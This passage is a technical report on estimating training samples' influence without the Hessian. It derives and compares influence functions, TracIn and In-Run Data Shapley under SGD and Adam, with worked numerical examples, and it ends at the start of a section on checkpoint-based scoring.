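# Hessian-free influence estimates for training samples under SGD and Adam

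## What a training sample's influence means and why the Hessian is avoided

Training data attribution estimates how individual training samples affect a finished model. People use it to find mislabelled data, decide what to train on, trace a bad prediction to its source and work out what data owners might be owed. A sample's influence is how much better or worse the model does on held-out examples because training included that sample. Measuring it directly means deleting the sample, training again and comparing the two models. Doing this for every sample in a dataset of n takes n extra training runs, so practitioners almost always estimate influence instead. In their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) separate methods that retrain repeatedly on different subsets from methods that compare the gradients of training and test examples.

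The best-known gradient-based estimate is the influence function, which comes from robust statistics. It requires the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For a neural network, inverting the Hessian directly takes far too much computation, and the inverse may not exist. Hessian-free estimates are attempts to avoid using this inverse.

### Parameters, losses and the two update rules

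A model has $p$ adjustable numbers, its parameters, which form a vector $\theta$. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on a sample $z$, and smaller is better. The gradient $\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$ is a vector of $p$ slopes, one per parameter, and a small move against it lowers the loss on $z$. A validation set $V$ consists of examples held out from training. The validation loss is the average over them:

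$$L_V(\theta) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{z'\in V}\ell(z';\theta).$$

Training starts from parameters $\theta_0$ and takes $T$ steps. At step $t$ the optimizer draws a mini-batch $B_t$ of $b$ samples and averages their gradients:

$$g_t = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{z\in B_t}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t).$$

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then moves the parameters against this average, by an amount that the learning rate $\eta_t$ sets:

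$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t.$$

Each sample in the batch contributes $-\frac{\eta_t}{b}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$ to the parameter update, and these contributions add up, which is why so much of the theory starts from SGD. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) sums the gradients instead of averaging them, so its learning rate absorbs the factor $1/b$.

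Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. Both start at zero, and all operations apply to each parameter separately:

$$m_{t+1} = \beta_1 m_t + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = \beta_2 v_t + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2,$$

$$\hat m_{t+1} = \frac{m_{t+1}}{1-\beta_1^{\,t+1}}, \qquad \hat v_{t+1} = \frac{v_{t+1}}{1-\beta_2^{\,t+1}}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t+1}}+\epsilon}.$$

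Dividing by $1-\beta^{t+1}$ corrects for starting the averages at zero, which would otherwise pull the early values towards zero. Kingma and Ba suggest $\beta_1=0.9$, $\beta_2=0.999$, $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ and a learning rate of 0.001. At the first step the corrected averages are $g_0$ and $g_0^2$, so each parameter with a non-negligible gradient moves by almost exactly the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. Multiplying every gradient in the run by the same positive constant leaves the steps unchanged, apart from the small effect of $\epsilon$.

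This complicates attribution. A sample's gradient enters $m$ directly and $v$ through a square, so a batch's update is no longer a simple sum of its samples' contributions. The gradient also keeps affecting later updates. With the default settings, about 35% of its initial weight in $m$ is left after ten further steps, and its weight in $v$ takes roughly 700 steps to halve. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, as the de facto modern optimizer. The paper notes that the existing formulas for following samples through training still assume SGD.

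### Three quantities that share the name "influence"

In this report, a positive influence score means the sample lowered the validation loss. Hammoudeh and Lowd call such samples proponents and samples with negative scores opponents.

**Leave-one-out retraining** compares a model trained on the full dataset $D$ with one trained on everything except $z$:

$$\mathrm{LOO}(z) = L_V(\theta_{D\setminus z}) - L_V(\theta_D).$$

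The score is positive when the model performs worse without the sample. Both runs depend on random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data, and an experimenter has to fix these or average over them. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) gives sensitivity to this randomness as one reason why researchers increasingly question leave-one-out as the target.

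**Trajectory-specific leave-one-out** stays within a single training run. Suppose the run used $z$ at step $s$. The alternative run is identical up to that step, omits $z$ from that one update, and then goes through exactly the same later batches to reach different final parameters $\theta'_T$:

$$\mathrm{TSLOO}_s(z) = L_V(\theta'_T) - L_V(\theta_T).$$

This score is for one use of a sample, so a document that appears twice in training has two scores. The idea goes back to Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, although their version omits the sample from every step that used it. They also keep dividing by the original batch size, so the remaining samples keep the same weight. If training passes over the data only once, removing a sample from all its steps is the same as removing it from one.

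**The loss change credited to a sample's own steps** involves no alternative run at all. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, use it as the idealized starting point for their method TracIn. If each step uses a single sample $z_t$, the credit is the total fall in loss over the steps that used $z$:

$$\mathrm{Credit}(z) = \sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\big(L_V(\theta_t)-L_V(\theta_{t+1})\big).$$

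Because each step uses exactly one sample, the credits of all samples add up to the total fall in validation loss over training. With larger batches, there is no obvious way to split a step's loss change exactly among the batch members, so Garima and colleagues divide up an approximation of it instead.

A two-step run is enough to distinguish the three quantities. The model has a single parameter $\theta$, and its loss on a sample with target $y$ is $\frac12(\theta-y)^2$. The training set contains sample A and a near-copy A′. Both have target 1, as does the one validation example. Training starts at $\theta_0=0$ with learning rate 0.5 and uses A first, then A′. The step on A moves the parameter from 0 to 0.5 and cuts the validation loss from 0.5 to 0.125. The step on A′ moves the parameter to 0.75 and cuts the loss to 0.031.

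If we remove A but still retrain for two steps, both steps use A′, the parameter again reaches 0.75, and A's leave-one-out score is zero. If we instead keep the original schedule and skip only A's update, the parameter stays at 0 in the first step and A′ moves it to 0.5 in the second. The final loss is then 0.125 instead of 0.031.

| Quantity | Sample A | Near-copy A′ |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining (two steps either way) | 0 | 0 |
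| Trajectory-specific leave-one-out | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| Loss change credited to the sample's steps | 0.375 | 0.094 |

Every number in the table is exact, so the disagreement isn't due to estimation error. Removing both samples would leave the parameter at 0 and raise the loss by 0.469, and only the credits add up to that figure. Garima and colleagues make a similar point in favour of their approach: deleting one of several near-copies is likely to have no effect even though the copies together matter. This argument is sound when the aim is to explain how training produced the model, but for someone deciding whether to delete A alone, zero is the right answer and 0.375 is badly misleading. The credits also depend on the order of the samples, so swapping A and A′ gives A′ the larger credit even though neither sample has changed.

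The influence measured by retraining without a sample also depends on when retraining stops. If retraining had stopped after one pass over the single remaining sample, leave-one-out would have given 0.094 instead of zero.

The two trajectory-specific scores are equal here only because the curvature and learning rate are the same at both steps. In a real network both change during training, and Wang and colleagues argue that a sample's influence score should depend on when the sample appears. They give the example of an early training document about quantum computing. Its effect on the final model fades if many similar documents follow, because the model could learn the same thing from them, but lasts if it remains one of a few.

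An estimator's target should be settled before the estimator is judged. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) states as a rule that a disagreement in rankings counts as a failure only when the estimate and the reference have the same counterfactual specification. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, breaks the specification into three choices: what to perturb, what happens to later data, and what to measure at the end. The choice about later data becomes important in reinforcement learning, where a changed model collects different data. Rege gives an example in which replaying the old data and collecting new data lead to influences of opposite sign. This difference does not arise with a fixed training set.

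### The classical formula

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the influence function from statistics into modern machine learning. Its target is leave-one-out retraining, and the derivation is short. Let $\hat\theta$ minimize the average training loss, and let $H$ be the Hessian of that average loss at $\hat\theta$. Add a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ to sample $z$. The new minimum is the point where the gradient of the reweighted loss vanishes. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon=0$, gives

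$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta).$$

Removing $z$ amounts to setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$, which shifts the parameters by about $\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$. Multiplying this shift by the validation gradient turns it into a change in validation loss:

$$\mathrm{LOO}(z)\;\approx\;\frac1n\,\nabla L_V(\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta).$$

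From right to left, the sample gradient is the pull that $z$ exerts on the parameters. At the minimum the pulls of all samples cancel, but each one is usually not zero, and samples that the model fits badly tend to pull hardest. The inverse Hessian converts the pull into a displacement. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training points. Where the loss curves steeply, the parameters barely move because even a small shift raises the loss on the other samples a lot. In a flat direction, the same pull moves them far. The validation gradient measures how much that displacement raises or lowers the loss on the held-out examples.

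The approximation can be close even for simple losses such as $\frac12(\theta-y)^2$, where the best parameter is the mean $\bar y$ of the $n$ targets and the Hessian is 1. The formula predicts that dropping a sample with target $y$ shifts the mean by $(\bar y-y)/n$. The true shift is $(\bar y-y)/(n-1)$, so with 100 samples the prediction is 1% too small.

Papers differ in the sign they give influence scores. Koh and Liang report the effect of giving a sample more weight, so their score has a minus sign in front and is negative for helpful samples. Wang and colleagues define ordinary leave-one-out with one sign and the trajectory-specific version with the other. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) first defines a step's contribution as the loss after minus the loss before, then flips the sign so that large positive values mark useful samples.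 Scores that follow the opposite convention from this report need a change of sign before they can be compared with the scores here.

The derivation requires three assumptions. Training must have reached the minimum, or the gradient condition does not hold. The minimum must be unique, so that "the model trained without $z$" refers to one model. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upward in every direction by at least some fixed amount. Strong convexity guarantees a unique minimum and an invertible Hessian. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights satisfies all three assumptions.

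Neural networks generally do not. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, point out that a network with more parameters than training samples has many equally good minima, and that the one it reaches depends on where training began. Training also often stops early, to save computation or avoid overfitting. The two-step run above stopped at $\theta=0.75$, short of the true minimum at $\theta=1$. At the minimum, every gradient is zero, so the formula gives both samples a score of zero, in agreement with leave-one-out retraining. At 0.75 it gives 0.031, which matches none of the values in the table.

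The Hessian of a network can also have zero or negative eigenvalues, which correspond to directions in which the loss is flat or curves downward. The usual fix is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H+\lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive number large enough to make the result invertible. Adding $\lambda I$ has the same effect as penalizing movement of the parameters away from their current values, so the damped formula no longer estimates the effect of ordinary retraining. Bae and colleagues found that such changes in what the formula estimates, more than approximation errors, explain most of the mismatch with retraining in networks.

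The Hessian also takes a lot of computation and memory. For a model with $p$ parameters, forming it from $n$ samples takes $O(np^2)$ operations and inverting it takes $O(p^3)$. For a network with a million parameters, which is small by current standards, the matrix has $10^{12}$ entries and takes up four terabytes at four bytes each. With a billion parameters, it takes up four exabytes. When Garima and colleagues ran influence functions as a baseline on an image classifier, they had to restrict the calculation to the network's last layer.

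### What "Hessian-free" can mean

Authors use "Hessian-free" for at least four ways to avoid this difficulty, some of which discard curvature while others keep it.

**Replacing the inverse Hessian by the identity matrix.** This is the sense in Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*. Up to a constant, what remains of the classical formula is a gradient dot product:

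$$\nabla L_V(\hat\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta).$$

A sample scores well if a step that reduces its own loss would also reduce the validation loss. Sindlinger and colleagues test this idea on language models using compressed and normalized gradients, and call it gradient similarity. Yang and colleagues defend replacing the influence function with the gradient dot product, partly because of how damping works. A small damping term $\lambda$ may not make the Hessian invertible, while a large one makes the damped inverse close to a multiple of the identity, so a heavily damped influence function ranks samples much as the dot product does.

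Replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity can still give the influence estimate the wrong sign. Suppose the validation gradient is $(1,1)$, the sample gradient is $(3,-1)$, and $H$ is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, meaning the loss has ten times as much curvature in the first direction as in the second. The dot product of the gradients is $3-1=2$, so the sample appears helpful. With the inverse Hessian included, the result is $0.3-1=-0.7$, so the sample appears harmful.

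Koh and Liang saw this happen on real data. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and left the inverse Hessian out of the score for a test image of a 7. Every training image of a 7 then looked helpful, though many were harmful. Yang and colleagues maintain that the dot product reliably indicates whether a sample helps or hurts, even where its size is off. Koh and Liang's result is a clear counterexample to that as a general rule, because the classical formula can be trusted for a simple convex model like theirs. Yang and colleagues also warn that the score can fail on poorly trained models, whose gradients are noisy.

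Methods such as TracIn change the target as well as the calculation. They credit loss changes to individual training steps, and for a small learning rate, the validation gradient and the parameter update are enough to estimate each change. Curvature enters only as a correction of order $\eta_t^2$, so there is no Hessian to invert, and the method needs neither convexity nor a converged model. The Hessian is needed again when the target is trajectory-specific leave-one-out, because the curvature at each later step determines how much of an early change remains at the end of training.

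In its older meaning, from numerical optimization, *Hessian-free* describes methods that use the Hessian $H$ only through its products with vectors. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) explains that these methods solve linear systems iteratively, which requires the product $Hu$ for a given vector $u$ but not the matrix itself. Automatic differentiation can compute that product by differentiating the scalar $\nabla L(\theta)^{\top}u$, where $L$ is the training loss, in about the time an ordinary gradient takes.

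Koh and Liang use Hessian-vector products to solve $Hs=\nabla L_V(\hat\theta)$ once for a given validation set. After that, each training sample requires only one gradient and one dot product with $s$. On a ten-class digit problem with 55,000 training images, estimates from a randomized version closely matched the results of actual retraining. The method still accounts for the full Hessian, up to solver error. It reduces the computation needed to apply the inverse Hessian but doesn't ensure that the inverse exists, so a neural network still needs damping.

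*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces curvature with sampled statistics. Starting from the trained model, the method takes noisy gradient steps that keep the parameters nearby and records the loss on every example of interest at each sampled point. In the sign convention used here, a training sample's score is the covariance between its loss and the validation loss, so a sample counts as helpful if the two tend to rise and fall together.

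The connection to the classical formula is easiest to see near a bowl-shaped minimum. There the sampled parameters vary more in flat directions than in steep ones, and their covariance matrix is proportional to the inverse Hessian. If both losses are roughly linear over that small region, the covariance between them is proportional to the validation gradient times the inverse Hessian times the sample gradient. Kreer and colleagues show that the classical influence is the leading term of this covariance whenever the Hessian is invertible, and that the covariance remains meaningful even when it isn't. The method requires a pass over all the training and validation examples of interest for every sampled set of parameters. Sampling well around a large network is also hard, and the usual convergence guarantees may not hold.

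Some computationally practical methods are not Hessian-free in any of these ways. K-FAC, one of the methods Sindlinger and colleagues test, builds an approximate Hessian for each linear layer from much smaller matrices, which it inverts.

From here on, "Hessian-free" mainly refers to replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix and to following training steps using only gradients. Both methods need little more than the gradients that training already computes, but they ignore curvature without estimating how much it would have changed the score.

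## Deriving the score from one SGD step

Measuring TracIn's credits exactly would require evaluating the validation loss before and after every training step. Garima and colleagues instead use a first-order approximation, which also splits each step's loss change among the samples in its batch.

### From the update to the score

Over a small step, the validation loss is close to linear. Expanding it around the current parameters gives

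$$L_V(\theta_{t+1}) = L_V(\theta_t) + \nabla L_V(\theta_t)^{\top}(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t) + O\big(\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\|^2\big).$$

Now drop the last term and substitute the SGD update, $\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t=-\eta_t g_t$. The fall in loss is then

$$L_V(\theta_t)-L_V(\theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta_t\,\nabla L_V(\theta_t)^{\top} g_t.$$

Because $g_t$ is an average over the batch, the right-hand side is a sum with one term per sample:

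$$\eta_t\,\nabla L_V(\theta_t)^{\top} g_t = \sum_{z\in B_t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\nabla L_V(\theta_t)^{\top}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t).$$

Each sample receives its own term. Adding up a sample's terms over all the steps that used it gives the TracIn score:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z)=\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\nabla L_V(\theta_t)^{\top}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t).$$

The validation gradient is an average over the validation examples, so a sample's score for the whole set is the average of its scores for the individual examples.

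The sign of each term depends on whether the sample's gradient and the validation gradient point in broadly the same direction. *TracIn* (Liu and Pruthi, 2021) illustrates this with a photograph of a zucchini in a seatbelt, which an image classifier should label "zucchini". Training on images of zucchinis lowers the loss on this photograph, and training on images of seatbelts raises it. Training on an image labeled "sunglasses" that also shows a seatbelt lowers the loss too, because it teaches the model that a visible seatbelt doesn't always mean the label is "seatbelt".

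The discarded term is of order $\eta_t^2$ at each step. Halving the learning rate cuts it to about a quarter, but training then needs about twice as many steps to cover the same distance. The total error over a run therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to the learning rate.

### Why exact credits add up, and where batches break the sum

With one sample per step, no approximation is necessary for the credits to add up. Garima and colleagues prove this in a short lemma:

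$$\sum_{z}\mathrm{Credit}(z)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(L_V(\theta_t)-L_V(\theta_{t+1})\big)=L_V(\theta_0)-L_V(\theta_T).$$

The first equality holds because every step belongs to exactly one sample. The second holds because each intermediate loss appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving only the first and last losses. The lemma requires neither a small learning rate nor a convex loss. Individual credits can still be negative because, as Mucsányi and colleagues point out, noise in SGD and overfitting can both raise the loss on a test example at some steps.

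First-order scores satisfy the lemma only approximately. In the earlier two-step run with sample A and its near-copy A′, the first-order scores are 0.5 and 0.125. They total 0.625, a third more than the true fall of 0.469. The learning rate of 0.5 is very large for that problem, so the loss flattens noticeably before each step ends.

The first equality fails when a step uses a batch of several samples. The losses before and after each step still telescope, so the batches' credits add up to the total fall in loss, but each credit now belongs to several samples. Although the parameter update splits exactly into one piece per sample, the loss change doesn't, because the loss is a curved function of the parameters and the effect of one piece depends on which others the optimizer applies with it.

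### A batch of two samples

A linear model with two weights illustrates this. For an input $x$, it predicts $w\cdot x$, and its loss is $\frac12(w\cdot x-y)^2$. The gradient is $(w\cdot x-y)\,x$, the prediction error times the input. The weights are $w=(0,0)$, so every prediction is zero. The learning rate is 0.1 and the batch holds two samples, A and B, so each score is 0.05 times a gradient dot product.

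| | Input | Target | Prediction error | Gradient | Dot product with validation gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | (−1, 0) | 1 | +0.05 |
| B | (1, 1) | −1 | 1 | (1, 1) | −1.5 | −0.075 |
| Validation | (1, 0.5) | 1 | −1 | (−1, −0.5) | – | – |

The model's predictions are too low for both A and the validation point. Their inputs overlap, so correcting the error on A also reduces the error on the validation point. The prediction for B is too high, and correcting it lowers the validation prediction, which is already too low. B's score is larger in magnitude because its input overlaps more with the validation input than A's does.

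The scores add up to −0.025, so to first order this step should raise the validation loss by 0.025. The average gradient is $(0, 0.5)$, so the step moves the weights to $(0,-0.05)$ and the validation prediction becomes −0.025. The actual loss goes from 0.5 to 0.5253125, a rise of 0.0253125.

The gap of 0.0003125 is exactly the second-order term of the expansion. Let $H_V$ be the Hessian of the validation loss, which here is the matrix with rows $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 0.25)$. Then

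$$\tfrac12\,\eta^2\,g^{\top}H_V\,g=\tfrac12\times 0.01\times 0.0625=0.0003125.$$

A quadratic loss has no higher-order terms, so nothing else is missing.

The prediction for the whole batch is off by only about 1%, partly because A's and B's gradients cancel in the first coordinate. Their separate effects are further from the first-order scores. If the step applied only A's gradient, still divided by two, the loss would fall by 0.04875. If it applied only B's, the loss would rise by 0.0778125. These add up to a rise of 0.0290625, which is larger than the actual rise. Another way to measure each sample's effect is to remove it from the full batch. By that measure, A lowers the loss by 0.0525 and B raises it by 0.0740625. The total is then a rise of 0.0215625, which is smaller than the actual rise.

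The two ways of measuring disagree because A's correction reduces the loss more after B's update. B moves the validation prediction further from its target, where the loss is steeper. Any exact split of the loss change must assign this interaction to A, B, or both.

### The score as a Shapley value

A standard answer comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a group's payoff among its members. Imagine the members joining one at a time, and record how much the payoff changes as each one joins. A member's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders of joining. For a batch $B$ of $b$ samples and a payoff $U(S)$ that any subset $S$ would earn, this is

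$$\phi_z(U)=\frac1b\sum_{k=0}^{b-1}\binom{b-1}{k}^{-1}\sum_{\substack{S\subseteq B\setminus\{z\}\\|S|=k}}\big[U(S\cup\{z\})-U(S)\big].$$

The Shapley value is the only way to divide a group's payoff among its members that has the following four properties. The shares add up to the payoff of the full group. Members who always contribute equally get equal shares. A member who never changes the payoff gets nothing. If the payoff is a sum of several payoffs, each member's share is the sum of their shares of those payoffs.

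Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, apply this to single training steps. They call their method In-Run Data Shapley, because earlier versions of Data Shapley defined the payoff as the performance of a model trained on $S$ alone and so needed retraining on many subsets. In the sign convention used here, their payoff for step $t$ is the fall in loss if only the gradients of the samples in $S$ enter the update:

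$$U_t(S)=L_V(\theta_t)-L_V\Big(\theta_t-\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{z\in S}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)\Big).$$

A sample's value for the run is the sum of its Shapley values over the steps that used it. In the two-sample batch, A contributes 0.04875 when it comes first and 0.0525 when it comes second, so its Shapley value for that step is the average, 0.050625.

| Way of scoring the samples | A | B | Total |
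|---|---|---|---|
| First-order score | 0.05 | −0.075 | −0.025 |
| Effect of the sample's gradient alone | 0.04875 | −0.0778125 | −0.0290625 |
| Effect of removing it from the full batch | 0.0525 | −0.0740625 | −0.0215625 |
| Shapley value | 0.050625 | −0.0759375 | −0.0253125 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the true change in loss. They extend the additivity lemma to batches, a case Garima and colleagues had left unresolved. However, calculating them exactly for a batch of 16 samples would require the validation loss for all 65,536 subsets at every step.

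The first-order approximation makes this enumeration unnecessary. With curvature dropped, the payoff of a subset is just the sum of its members' terms:

$$U_t(S)\approx\sum_{z\in S}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\nabla L_V(\theta_t)^{\top}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t).$$

Adding $z$ then changes the payoff by the same amount whichever samples are already there. The Shapley value averages these changes, so for the approximate payoff it is exactly the TracIn term for that step. This justifies TracIn's seemingly equal split of the batch in a way that Garima and colleagues did not, but it doesn't improve accuracy, since the formula is the same.

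Wang, Mittal and colleagues say that their first-order score equals "TracIN-Ideal", but Garima and colleagues use that name only for the exact loss change with one sample per step. The formulas also handle batch size differently. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) describes first-order In-Run Data Shapley as TracIn with the batch size set to 1. The difference is whether the factor $1/b$ appears separately or is included in the learning rate.

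The Shapley fairness properties hold for a series of separate one-step games and don't carry over to a model actually trained on $S$. Each $U_t(S)$ starts from $\theta_t$, the parameters that training on all the data had reached by then, so a sample left out of $S$ at step 10 has still shaped the starting point at step 11. Wang, Mittal and colleagues interpret the payoff summed over all steps as the cumulative loss change if training had used only a subset of the data, but the sum doesn't account for how leaving out a sample would change later starting points.

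### What the second-order version adds

Keeping the second-order term brings back the interactions between samples. Write $H_{V,t}$ for the Hessian of the validation loss at $\theta_t$ and $g_z$ for $\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$. The curvature part of the payoff is

$$-\frac{\eta_t^2}{2b^2}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}g_i^{\top}H_{V,t}\,g_j,$$

which contains a term for every pair of samples. When $z$ joins a subset $S$, the double sum grows by $g_z^{\top}H_{V,t}\,g_z$ plus twice the interaction of $z$ with each sample already in $S$. In a random order, any other sample comes before $z$ half the time. The factor of two and the one-half cancel, and the Shapley value for the step becomes

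$$\phi_z\approx\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\nabla L_V(\theta_t)^{\top}g_z-\frac{\eta_t^2}{2b^2}\,g_z^{\top}H_{V,t}\sum_{j\in B_t}g_j.$$

The correction is $+0.000625$ for A and $-0.0009375$ for B. Adding it to the first-order scores gives the exact Shapley values in the table. The result is exact only because this loss is quadratic. For a neural network, an error of order $\eta_t^3$ remains.

The second-order score is Hessian-free only in the older sense, since it needs a Hessian-vector product but not the Hessian matrix itself. It uses the Hessian of the validation loss to correct for that loss's curvature within one step, whereas the classical influence function uses the Hessian of the training loss.

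There is a simpler way to see the correction. The sum of the batch's gradients is $b\,g_t$, so the formula is the same as

$$\phi_z\approx\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,g_z^{\top}\Big(\nabla L_V(\theta_t)-\frac{\eta_t}{2}H_{V,t}\,g_t\Big).$$

To first order, the expression in brackets is the validation gradient halfway through the step. In the example, the halfway point is $w=(0,-0.025)$, where the validation gradient is $(-1.0125,-0.50625)$. Multiplying its dot products with A's and B's gradients by 0.05 again gives 0.050625 and −0.0759375. The second-order score uses approximately the average validation gradient along the step, whereas the first-order score uses the gradient at the start.

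Wang, Mittal and colleagues emphasize how the interaction term affects duplicates. Suppose the earlier example had used A and A′ together in one batch, again with learning rate 0.5. Each would have a first-order score of 0.25, which the interaction term would lower to 0.1875. The scores would then add up to 0.375, the true fall in loss for that step. The copies would share the credit equally, unlike when training used them one after the other.

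The sum in the formula covers only the current batch, although the paper describes the effect as distributing value among similar points in the training set. Copies that appear at different steps have no interaction term. An earlier copy affects a later one's score only by changing the parameters where later gradients are computed, and in a large dataset most near-copies will land in different batches. The sharing also requires the validation loss to curve upward along the copies' gradient. Where it curves downward, the correction raises their scores.

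In the paper's GPT-2 experiments, using the second-order score changed the rankings little. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite training texts, then checked how high each original ranked among about 320,000 training texts when its rewrite served as the validation example. For heavily rewritten texts, the average rank was 32.3 with the first-order score and 32.0 with the second-order score. For new texts on a similar topic, the averages were 145.6 and 141.6. These averages come from only three groups of texts, which is too few to establish a small advantage for either score.

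Interactions between samples matter more when choosing a set than when ranking samples one by one. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026), which selects and reweights data for fine-tuning language models, notes that a set's utility is not the sum of its samples' utilities because of the second-order term. Two samples that each look useful may be redundant together. The method approximates the utility of a candidate set using only the step size and the gradients of the training and validation samples.

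### How large the error is at one step

One can easily check the approximation at any step by comparing the first-order prediction for the batch with the measured change in loss. Garima and colleagues did this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a network of three hidden layers and 240,000 parameters. For each of 100 random test images, they compared the two quantities at every parameter update. The Pearson correlation was 0.978.

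This is strong agreement, but a correlation ignores scale. In the two-step run above, every first-order score is a third too high, yet the correlation with the true changes would be 1. The test also compares totals for whole batches, so it cannot detect errors in how each total is divided among the samples.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues measured the relative error of the first- and second-order predictions on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They drew 20 random non-empty subsets from a given batch and compared the predictions for each subset with the true loss change from an SGD step on those samples alone. They averaged the relative errors after removing 20% as outliers, since a true change near zero makes the relative error very large.

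| Learning rate | First-order error | Second-order error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | generally under 5% | generally under 2% |
| 0.0001 | generally under 10% | generally under 4% |

A learning rate ten times smaller should make the first-order relative error about ten times smaller, but the reported bound doubles. The paper attributes this to numerical error, since the true loss change is tiny at the lower rate and rounding makes up a larger share of it. That is plausible, though rounding should hurt both approximations, and the second-order one still does clearly better at the lower rate. The figures are best read as rough upper limits on the error of the expansion.

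They also apply to subsets, not single samples. A subset drawn at random from a batch contains about half of it, and a single sample's contribution is the difference between the payoffs of two such subsets. A 5% error in each payoff could be a much larger share of that difference, unless the two errors mostly cancel. Neither experiment measured the error in the difference directly.

Both tests assume that the optimizer takes an SGD step. The same formula is less accurate under Adam, even for a single step. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its estimates have a correlation of 0.84 with the true loss changes, compared with 0.999 for a formula built for Adam.

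Small errors at single steps can also add up to a large one. *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) starts from the same first-order expansion but divides the change in training loss among a network's parameters instead of its samples. It compares the sum of the one-step predictions with the actual fall in loss over training. For a small MNIST network trained by plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.5, the predicted fall was more than 40 times the actual one. With momentum (a running average of past gradients) and a learning rate of 0.05, it was still 2.7 times too large, and for a larger image classifier, also trained with momentum, it was almost 13 times too large.

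The errors accumulate because they mostly have the same sign. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) separates a mini-batch gradient into the true training gradient and noise, and shows that the noise adds two terms to the one-step change in training loss. The product of the noise with the true gradient averages to zero, but a second term, which depends on the squared size of the noise, accumulates over steps. The first-order prediction omits this second term. Late in training, the dot product of the mini-batch gradient with the true gradient is still positive on average, even though the loss has almost stopped falling. The first-order sum therefore keeps adding predicted decreases in loss that curvature and noise cancel.

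These results concern the loss on the training set, but held-out loss bends in the same way. Ignoring higher-order terms, a step lowers the validation loss only if

$$\eta_t<\frac{2\,\nabla L_V(\theta_t)^{\top}g_t}{g_t^{\top}H_{V,t}\,g_t},$$

assuming that the numerator and denominator are both positive. Above this limit the loss rises even though the batch's first-order scores add up to a positive number. *Training trajectories, mini-batch losses and the curious role of the learning rate* (2023) shows how differently a step can affect seen and unseen data. Three-quarters of the way through training an ImageNet classifier, one step along a batch's gradient could cut the loss on that same batch from 1.8 to 0.5. On a separate batch, only a sufficiently small learning rate brought any improvement.

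Lan and colleagues removed nearly all the error by also computing the gradient at the middle and end of each step and taking a weighted average, subdividing steps more finely where necessary. In the worst case, the total error fell from about 4,250% to 0.27%. The same correction would work for sample scores, because the SGD update splits exactly among the batch's samples regardless of which validation gradient multiplies it. The correction requires at least one extra validation gradient per step.

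The scores can correlate highly with MNIST loss changes even when their total is badly inflated. If curvature inflated every score by the same factor, the ranking of samples would not change, and only the claim that the scores account for the total fall in loss would be wrong. But the inflation varies over training with the learning rate, the noise and the curvature, so samples that appear at the worst-approximated steps can move up or down the ranking for reasons unrelated to their content.

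Even a perfect one-step measurement would not show a sample's effect on the final model, because later steps can make up for a skipped one, as the step on A′ mostly did for A in the two-step run. Deng and colleagues find that estimates of this final effect get worse as the learning rate rises and as more steps follow the one that used the sample. The correlation of 0.978 and the GPT-2 error rates do not measure the effects of those later steps.

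## Scoring from saved checkpoints or the final model alone

Computing TracIn as derived above requires the parameters and the batch from every training step. Hardly anyone keeps those, but most training runs save occasional checkpoints, so Garima and colleagues replaced the sum over steps with a sum over checkpoints. Later researchers often used only one checkpoint, usually the final model.

### From every step to a few checkpoints

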